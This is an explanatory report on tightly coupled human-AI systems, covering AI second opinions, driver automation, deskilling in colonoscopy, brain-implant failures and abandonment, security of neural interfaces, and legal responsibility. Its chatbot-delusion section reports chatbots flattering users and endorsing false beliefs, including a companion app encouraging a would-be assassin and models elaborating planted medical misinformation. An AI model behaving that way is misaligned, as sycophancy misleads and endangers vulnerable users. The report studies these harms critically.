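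Showing the AI a person's answer first can also make the AI less independent. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared two ways for 70 doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnosis first, while others wrote their own and pasted it in with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and only 3% of the time when the AI had. The researchers did this analysis after the trial and the sample was small, but the gap is wide. It suggests that when a doctor asks for a second opinion this way, the AI partly repeats the doctor's own.

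Overall scores were similar in either order: 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% for doctors without the AI. Deferring to the AI did little harm to the doctors' scores because it scored nearly 90% by itself. The trial therefore doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. To get two independent opinions, a designer would have to collect both before showing either.

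### Drivers who share the task with a machine

Partly automated cars provide a longer record of people monitoring a machine while sharing its task. The car steers and maintains its speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Since little goes wrong on most trips, the driver's attention tends to wander. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the two seconds it might take the driver to look up and understand what is happening.

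The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, compared these systems to power windows, a convenience rather than a safety feature. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for some years, and newer systems may do better. The results also don't show that partial automation causes crashes. One plausible reason it hasn't made driving safer, even though it steers steadily and never tires, is that drivers pay less attention when they use it.

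A closer link may help people catch errors. The Verge Today (2024) reports on an IIHS survey which found that drivers were more likely to stay alert if they could correct the steering without switching the system off. In the other cars, correcting the steering ends the automation, which gives drivers a reason not to do it. This is some of the better evidence that close links keep people engaged, although drivers who choose different makes of car may themselves differ.

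Removing the driver has worked better so far than asking her to supervise. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars also have much more capable technology than partially automated cars and operate only in certain areas, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver. The comparison does show that keeping a person in the loop doesn't automatically add safety, especially when her job is to do nothing for hours and then react within seconds.

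### Delusions that involve chatbots

Conversations about a person's own life often have no outside check. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that a person and a chatbot can develop false beliefs together, so it is misleading to say that the AI simply gave the person false information. She calls these beliefs distributed delusions, using the term loosely enough to include false memories and one-sided accounts of a break-up as well as psychosis. Her argument extends the work of Clark and Chalmers, and of Hernández-Orallo and Vold, to cases where the extended thinking goes wrong.

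Sometimes the AI introduces the error. Osler imagines a man with memory loss who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist, perhaps with a generated picture of him standing in it, and he sets off to find a place he now remembers visiting.

In other cases the person brings the false belief and the chatbot helps develop it. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later told him that the plan could work. Psychiatrists judged that he had psychosis. Osler also discusses Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness. After long conversations with ChatGPT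 about the idea of a simulated world, Torres came to believe that he was trapped in one.

Osler thinks chatbots are unusually good at sustaining such beliefs because they store and organise a person's thoughts like a notebook, but also answer like a companion. People normally rely on companions to confirm what is real. A friend might have looked alarmed or asked Chail awkward questions, but the chatbot agreed with him. Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler speculates that the chatbot's agreement helped Chail act on his belief by making it feel shared.

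Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this, because a chatbot usually has no information about a user's life beyond what the user has told it. When she told Claude that her mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and suggested ways to recover the money.

Experiments support parts of this account. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* which found that leading chatbots commonly flatter and agree with their users. This made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and it increased their trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes chatbots that repeated false medical details planted in a question and often elaborated on them. In terms of the loop,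 these chatbots returned more than 100% of the error. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced this behaviour, so developers can lower the AI's share of g even when the user cannot lower theirs.

These cases don't show how often chatbots cause delusions. Reporters and courts bring them to light because they are striking, and there is no comparison group. Someone becoming psychotic may also talk to a chatbot more because she is unwell and has withdrawn from other people, so the long conversations may be partly a symptom. Chail already believed he was an assassin when he started talking to the chatbot, and nobody can know what he would have done without it. Torres's case points more strongly to the chatbot because he had no earlier illness, but people who develop psychosis for other reasons also have no history of it before their first episode.

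The available prevalence data don't settle whether chatbots contribute to psychosis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or around 560,000 of some 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate includes these users regardless of what caused their symptoms. Psychotic disorders begin in very roughly 25 of every 100,000 people each year, so about 200,000 of the 800 million would have developed one within a year even if chatbots had no effect.

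Researchers could use dated conversation records to check whether a user's beliefs were already strange when the long conversations began. An AI company could also give a random half of its users a version that agrees with them less, and compare how often signs of delusion appear or get worse in each group.

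## What happens when the link fails, is attacked or is removed

In a tightly coupled system, the person may be in more danger once the AI stops than while it is running, though most work on AI safety is about what a running AI might do to people. Suppose a translator scores 70 out of 100 for accuracy when she works alone and 90 with an AI assistant. Two years later the assistant goes offline for a week and she scores 60, because she is out of practice at the passages she used to leave to it. Her score has dropped by 30 points, 10 more than the assistant had added. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this kind of loss atrophy, and their definition of an extender allows for it.

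She may still be better off on average. If the assistant works on a fraction p of days, her average score is

90p + 60(1 − p),

which is above 70 whenever p is more than a third. An average is the wrong measure, though, if a bad translation can hurt someone. Say a hospital needs a score of at least 65 for leaflets about medicine doses. The translator met that standard before she had the assistant and meets it while the assistant works, but she falls short during an outage. If nobody tests her unaided, neither she nor the hospital will know.

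A publisher that sends whole novels to a batch service can usually switch to a competitor when the service fails. Separation still leaves some dependence, because a publisher that has dismissed its translators can't do the work itself. But it can also hire people who have kept up their skills, whereas the translator has to rebuild her own skills.

### Doctors who work without their AI

Researchers have looked for this kind of loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI programs can now analyse the video as the doctor watches and mark possible growths. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

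*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. As part of a trial, the program came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the program's introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

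On days with the AI, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the period after its introduction would conclude that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could distort randomised trials of such programs. If doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working alone, the AI will look more useful than it is.

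The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this heavier workload could explain the fall. Busy doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and those are the growths most likely to become cancer.

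A later trial in Norway took the AI away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

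| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | Without it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when they were still using AI on other days. The loss could also be limited to small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

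But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement may have hidden some decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. That study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but it doesn't establish that AI makes them worse.

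It is unclear exactly what the doctors lost, if anything. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. If the Polish doctors had only got used to searching less, they might recover quickly, but if they had become worse at recognising adenomas, they would need retraining. A randomised trial that switched doctors between long periods with and without AI could measure how fast their skill falls and returns.

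A more separate AI might not solve the problem. In another cited experiment, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from an AI. A hospital could have its AI check the images only after the doctor has finished, but she might still search less carefully if she knew a check was coming.

### The safety record of brain implants

Removing a brain implant takes an operation, whereas a translator can stop using an AI assistant by closing its window. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews research on the risks of these implants and distinguishes four kinds: injury to the patient, such as bleeding, infection or a seizure; changes in the tissue or blood vessels around the device; technical faults; and the consequences of losing a function the patient relies on. These consequences can occur even if the implant has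 never injured the patient.

BrainGate, a long-running research programme whose implants connect to a computer through the skin, followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days and recorded 68 device-related harmful events, six of them serious. That is about two events per person per year, and one serious event for every five or six years of use. Around half of the 68 events involved irritated skin near the connector. No one had a device-related infection inside the skull or deep in the tissue that required a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant.

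Most other groups are smaller. In the SWITCH trial, four people received an implant inside a vein in the brain, and none of them had a blocked vein after a year. If the true risk of a blockage is r, the chance of seeing none in four people is

(1 − r)⁴.

The chance of four successes in a row stays above 5% until r, the risk of failure in each case, reaches about 53%. A risk that high is unlikely for other reasons, but four successes aren't enough to rule it out.

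The number of publications makes the evidence look larger than it is. According to a count that Xing and colleagues cite, 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 involved 67 people with implants and produced 165 papers. A reader who treated each paper as a new group of patients would count many people more than once. Researchers also define harm and measure exposure differently, so they can't simply add up the events from different studies.

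Long-term data are even scarcer. Scientists found damage to the materials in electrodes taken from three people after about two and a half to six years, but they usually can't see such damage while an implant is in use. They also can't tell from a steady or weak signal alone whether the surrounding tissue is healthy. Reports often include little about what happened after a participant stopped using the device. Xing and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rank kinds of implant by safety.

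One woman in Utrecht used her implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use began to decline about six years after implantation and ended at seven and a half years, when her control became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. A safety record that counted only infections and broken parts would not show this loss of control. For this reason, Xing and colleagues want doctors to test a backup communication method before they implant a device.

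### Three ways to lose an implant

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, began to lose control of his cursor about a month after his operation in January 2024. Many of the fine threads that carry the electrodes had pulled out of position in his brain, though he told The Week (2026) that he had assumed someone on the team had turned off a software switch and forgotten to turn it back on. According to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, Neuralink told him that 85% of the threads had moved, which would leave only about ten of the implant's 64 in place.

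Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) gives his cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. He reached 4.6 in his first research session, but his best daily score fell to about 2 after the threads moved. It rose to about 8 after Neuralink's engineers made the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved the translation of those signals into movement, and changed the interface. The engineers scored roughly 10 using a mouse. Scientific American reports that he could no longer click, so he had to select things by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds.

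Arbaugh's recovery is a point in favour of adaptive decoders, since better software made up for most of the lost hardware without another operation. Neuralink's engineers initially proposed more surgery, but the clinical team wanted to try everything else first. He was fortunate, though, that the company worked intensively on his case. Someone whose computer mouse fails can find the fault by plugging in another one, without the manufacturer's help. Arbaugh couldn't tell what was wrong, and his old alternative was a mouth-held stick that a caregiver had to put in place.

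Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on its second participant says that surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. It reports no observed thread retraction in him. In 2026 Arbaugh said that no later participant had experienced the problem he had. These accounts come from the company and its best-known patient. Neuralink hadn't published a formal scientific report on Arbaugh's case when Scientific American wrote about it in June 2024.

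Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, lost an implant that still worked. It monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. Its algorithm became more accurate as it learned from her recordings, and she came to rely on its warnings. In press coverage quoted by jmason.ie (2024), she said she and the device had "bonded instantly" and "we became one". NeuroVista, its maker, ran out of money in 2013 and advised the trial's participants to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, offering to remortgage their house. According to the Miami Herald, the battery was designed to last only three years, so she would have needed continuing support even if she had kept the implant.

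*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) argues that the removal robbed her of abilities to act that she had gained through the device. Her testimony is strong evidence of grief, but weaker evidence that the removal left her less able than she was before the implant. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017), based on interviews with six people from the trial, found that the device could make a person feel more in control but could also cause severe distress. A company can't assume that all users will want to keep an implant, or that all will be glad to lose it.

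*Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on consent and brain implants, explains why Leggett's attachment matters. Losing a device that a user experiences as a tool is much like losing a keyboard, but if the device has become part of how she acts and thinks of herself, removing it may feel more like losing part of her body. This is a problem for consent because a participant agrees to the removal before she knows what the device will mean to her.

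Blind people who used the Argus II retinal implant lost the manufacturer's support while the device was still in their eyes. The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the following year. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the company's retinal implants and could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in the New York subway when her device beeped and shut down. It never worked again, and she left it in her eye because removing it would have meant more surgery. Another user couldn't get the company's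 advice on whether an MRI scan would be safe for him.

Companies also close separate AI services, and their customers may lose data or have to change how they work. But those customers can usually switch to another service, and they aren't left with hardware in their bodies that complicates a hospital scan. Leggett had no competing implant to switch to, and having one might not have helped much, since switching would normally require another operation.

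### Attacks on neural interfaces

Neuralink's engineers restored Arbaugh's control by changing the software that interprets his brain signals, and an attacker with the same access could also change it. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an August 2026 review, argues that different kinds of implant are converging on the same parts: sensors, a decoder, an output or stimulator, a power supply and a wireless link. An attacker could exploit each of these parts in a different way.

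Stolen brain recordings could reveal details of someone's health or, if she has a speech implant, what she is trying to say. Recordings from a speech implant can include traces of inner speech, so a thief might also learn words she never meant to say aloud. An attacker who altered the decoder could change or block her words. If the implant also stimulates the brain, an attacker could cause unwanted sensations or interfere with treatment. Cutting the power or wireless link would be a simpler attack, but it could leave her unable to call for help.

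*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) predicts that interfaces that read from and write to the brain will be one of the most transformative uses of AI within the next decade. It focuses on medically supervised devices, including some that adjust their own stimulation as a patient's condition changes. In such a self-adjusting device, a false reading could quickly lead to the wrong stimulation, and there would be little of the slack that Perrow thought keeps failures from spreading.

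There is no well-documented case of a criminal attacking someone's implanted brain-computer interface, but so few people have one that attackers have had little reason to try. The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns heart implants. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. The evidence on brain signals comes from experiments. In 2012 the computer scientist Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures to volunteers wearing cheap scalp headsets and found that their brain responses made it somewhat easier to guess private facts, such as which bank they used.

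Since 2023, US law has required companies that apply to sell an internet-capable medical device to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide updates, and list the device's software components. Under FDA guidance, a device should also check who is sending it commands, encrypt sensitive data, detect altered software, keep a record of security events, and maintain its essential functions during an attack. The law applies to applications for sale, but most brain-computer interfaces are still in trials, for which the FDA asks for less. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a September 2026 review of devices that stimulate the brain, also calls for strict authentication and encryption standards.

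Encryption protects recordings from outsiders, but it doesn't determine what the company holding them may do with them. A July 2026 paper, summarised in Mass General Research Institute's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users*, lists unclear ownership among the gaps in current protections. Ownership matters even more to a participant whose device maker goes bankrupt, because her recordings may be among the few assets the company has left to sell.

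Some defences also conflict with other kinds of safety. A paramedic may need to turn off a stimulator without knowing its password. Remote updates fix weaknesses but also give attackers another way in, so a device has to verify every update. If the company closes, the updates stop, and its implants become less secure as people discover new weaknesses in them.

An attack on a separate AI agent could do more total damage than an attack on a speech implant, since one agent may have access to thousands of customers' accounts. But the agent's owner can cut off its access, restore the data from a backup and start again. Someone with a speech implant can turn off its wireless link, but if the implant needs that link to produce words, she gives up her voice until someone secures the link. She may reasonably decide to keep using a device she knows is vulnerable.

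### Designing for removal

Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers build extenders so that removing them doesn't disable the user. For software, a common suggestion is to have people work without it regularly, but the Polish study suggests this may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, even frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. A hospital that schedules days without AI should therefore also measure how doctors do on those days, and give extra training to anyone whose results decline.

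With an implant, much of the preparation has to happen before surgery. The backup that Xing and colleagues recommend will help only if the patient and her caregivers keep practising with it, since someone who hasn't used a letter board for three years may be slow when she needs one. A company could set aside money at the start of a trial to pay for batteries, repairs and removal if it goes bankrupt. It could also give an independent hospital the technical documents needed to maintain the device. This might have let Leggett keep her implant longer, though somebody would still have had to pay for each new battery and operation.

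Healthy users may have more ability to lose than patients. A man who can't speak before he receives an implant may be devastated to lose it, but his speech can't become much worse than it was. A healthy person who lets an implant do some of her remembering or reasoning starts with abilities that can decline through disuse. If the link were as seamless as Urban and Naam imagined, she couldn't easily predict what she would lose without it.

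Researchers could test how well a user performs without her implant by planning short breaks while support is still available. With her consent and a caregiver present, they would turn the device off for an hour, then perhaps for a day, and compare her test score with one from before she received it. If she scored 70 before the implant and 60 during the break, they could help her regain the lost skill before a fault or a bankruptcy made the break permanent.

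## Who is responsible for what a human-AI unit does

A woman uses a neural interface to control a robot arm. The interface blends her commands with an AI's, and the arm tips a pan of boiling water over her caregiver. If she and the AI count as one extended person, she spilled the water, and the arm's maker can claim that its product only carried out her will, even if she was trying to move the arm the other way. If the AI counts as a separate agent, she can blame it, even if she steered the arm into the pan on purpose.

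Hernández-Orallo and Vold were more worried about makers escaping blame. Software makers usually use licences to put responsibility on the user, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold thought makers of extenders might well do the same. They asked, for example, whether responsibility for a mistaken diagnosis changes when a doctor makes it with a program's help rather than the program making it alone.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

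*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by harming a person.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot stopped working, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

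The pilots made serious mistakes, and lowering the nose early on would probably have saved the plane. But American news reports focused on the pilots, and a typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and regulators have kept that wording for decades while computers took over most of the flying.

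In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had little to do, and she was looking down shortly before the crash. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

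Elish studied a few famous accidents, mostly through press coverage, so her cases don't show how often operators get the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while its screen indicated that no dose had gone out. Blame fell on the manufacturer in that case, where the operators couldn't have known anything was wrong and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. People who use a closely coupled system are more exposed to blame, because they are usually taking part when something goes wrong.

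For a robot arm, engineers could help settle many disputes by recording the user's command and the AI's separately. An investigator could then work out where the arm would have gone on the user's command alone. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require separate records of the two commands. A revised EU directive on product liability should also help the caregiver. It applies to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, makers can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a licence that makes the user responsible wouldn't protect the arm's maker if the AI was defective.

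### Disowning an act

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

People may also behave worse when they act through a machine. In experiments that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Fewer than a fifth stayed honest when a machine reported for them and they could set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. But these experiments tested handing over a task, which is a loose link, and someone who confirms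 every sentence before her implant speaks it has less room to deny that she meant it.

Users also steer a model by choosing among its outputs. If a Loom user asks for five paragraphs about a rival and publishes the one that falsely accuses him of fraud, she is responsible for the accusation, although the model wrote every word. It would be different if she was trying to say "Freud", her speech decoder produced "fraud", and she had no chance to correct it. A fair test in both cases is what she could have known and prevented, which doesn't depend on whether the model is part of her.

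### How an extender can change its user's responsibility

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that an extender may also affect whether its user is fit to be blamed at all. On the account they adopt, a moral agent can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusions. These capacities come in degrees, and someone can have them in some situations but not others.

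In one thought experiment, Riku can't read other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He would like to respond well, but he can't deliberate about a hurt he doesn't know about, which is a good reason not to blame him. He then starts wearing a smart helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and tone of voice. Once he has learned to use it, he can deliberate about these situations, so he becomes responsible for how he acts in them.

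The example leaves out the helmet's errors. If the helmet mistakes a colleague's anger for amusement, Riku has the same excuse he had without it, but people may be less willing to accept that excuse because they now expect him to know. He also can't easily check the helmet's readings, because he needs its help to read emotions.

Telakivi and colleagues also describe losses. Reko lets an app plan his days until he feels that his decisions are no longer his own, and they conclude that the app has undermined his status as a moral agent. This could become a convenient excuse, but they limit it by making the judgement depend on whether he chose the app and knew the risks. Similarly, the law holds a man who is too drunk to drive safely responsible for drinking and getting into the car. Reko would be responsible for keeping the app after he noticed what it was doing, unless he could no longer give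 it up or his employer required it.

### The nominal human

A rule that applies only to autonomous systems gives firms a reason to add a person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that firms could use extended humans wherever the law forbids a machine to act alone. They call these people extended "zombies", who would take part in name only and be there to take the blame.

European data protection law already has a version of this problem. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid the restriction by having a clerk sign off a computer's credit score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole by ruling that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

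The AI Act classifies a stand-alone system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list, which includes selecting job applicants and assessing students. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose, and that a provider can't escape the category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act does exempt some systems with minor roles, such as those that only prepare for an assessment or improve work a person has finished. An extender would seldom qualify for these exemptions. An assistant that makes suggestions while a recruiter is still forming her opinion isn't improving finished work, and the Commission regards a specific recommendation about a case as more than preparation. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version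 won't be binding.

So the Act resists the simplest form of the loophole, but most extenders have no purpose on its high-risk list. The oversight duty doesn't cover a chatbot that someone consults about her marriage, however closely she is coupled to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that under the Act, a design that encourages over-reliance isn't a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

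### What the EU oversight duty requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The duty was postponed in July 2026 and will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

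The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies this list to a recruiter who assesses applicants with an AI all day and to the man with ALS who speaks through an implant.

| The overseer must be able to | Recruiter | Man with the speech implant |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Only partly, since she rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done | Yes for wrong words, because he knows what he meant to say |
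| Stay aware of automation bias | She can know about it and still be affected | Yes, though a plausible wrong word may slip past |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if the AI shows its reasons | Yes, the words are on his screen |
| Disregard or override it | Yes on paper, but she needs an opinion of her own to know when | Yes, he can correct a sentence |
| Stop the system safely | Yes | He can stop it, but then he loses his best means of speaking |

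The man is more closely linked to his AI than the recruiter is to hers, yet he is the better overseer in most respects. He knows the right answer because it is his own intention, whereas neither the recruiter nor her AI has direct access to the facts about an applicant. A tightly coupled user can probably meet Article 14 when the task is to express what she wants, but she may meet it only formally when the task is to judge something else.

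The law sets few requirements for how well oversight must work. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that the bias also has workplace causes, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. They add that such a duty is hard to enforce, because often no one can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Awareness may not achieve much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them bad advice. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so when the man with the implant talks to his family, no deployer has to assign a competent overseer and oversight is left to him.

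Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, so one person working with an AI can't meet this rule. The law allows exceptions for police and border control. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If the same misleading images tend to fool them both, the figure could be close to 20%.

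### Human control of weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. US Defense Department policy, as revised in 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limiting the rest so that a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

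The presence of a person helps decide which rules apply to a weapon. The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The US policy requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it exempts semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose a headset marks targets for a soldier, and a weapon fires when she confirms one with a brain signal. She has selected each target, so the weapon would probably escape both the proposed ban and the review. That could be true even if she confirmed a target every five seconds and knew only what the headset showed her.

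Even without a neural interface, people may already be approving an AI's decisions with little review. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and said analysts checked each one independently.

Many campaigners and governments ask instead for "meaningful human control", a term that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Definitions vary, but most would require the soldier to have enough time and information to make a real decision, and the ability to refuse. She would probably not meet that standard. A treaty that used it would be harder to evade by adding a human in name only than one that just required somebody to press the button.

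### Who may alter the AI half

Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that whatever an extended person creates should belong to her, and that nobody should interfere with her extender without permission or take it away because she can no longer afford it. In practice, a company usually owns the software and can change it overnight. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's own mind, and proposes public or co-operative ownership and AI that runs on the user's own device.

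Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, make a legal argument.

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. A device can be such a part if it is properly integrated with her, which means that she and the device continually affect each other.
3. Intentionally compromising an integrated device is therefore plausibly assault.

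They compare two people whose laptops a hacker has ruined. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging it around the way he thinks, and they argue that only he is a victim of assault. Their most persuasive case is Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, who has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police who thought he was filming them tried to pull the antenna from his head. If the police had damaged it and scrambled his sense of colour, "property damage" would seem a poor description of the harm.

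Carter and Palermos answer the objection that owners can replace devices by arguing that smashing a bionic limb would still be more than property damage if it worked as well as a natural one. They admit that a backup can restore most of today's laptops within hours. Their argument is stronger for a speech decoder, because the user and the decoder may have spent months adapting to each other.

Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, answers that calling this assault either just renames the harm or wrongly assumes that people have a stronger moral right against assault than against property damage. This seems right about the label. Destroying someone's only means of speech is terrible even if the device is legally property, and a legislature could base the penalty on the harm to the victim without deciding whether the device is part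 of her mind.

Assault also requires intent, so it fits a hacker better than a company that updates its model for everyone or goes bankrupt and abandons its implants. For updates, a consent rule would be more useful. It could require a company to get the user's agreement before changing how her decoder behaves, and to let her return to the earlier version, but still allow it to fix security faults immediately.

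### What neural-data laws protect

Lawmakers have so far done more to protect the information in these devices than to keep the devices working. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They called for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advised against non-therapeutic use on children, and warned employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so a patient can't enforce it in court unless her government turns it into law.

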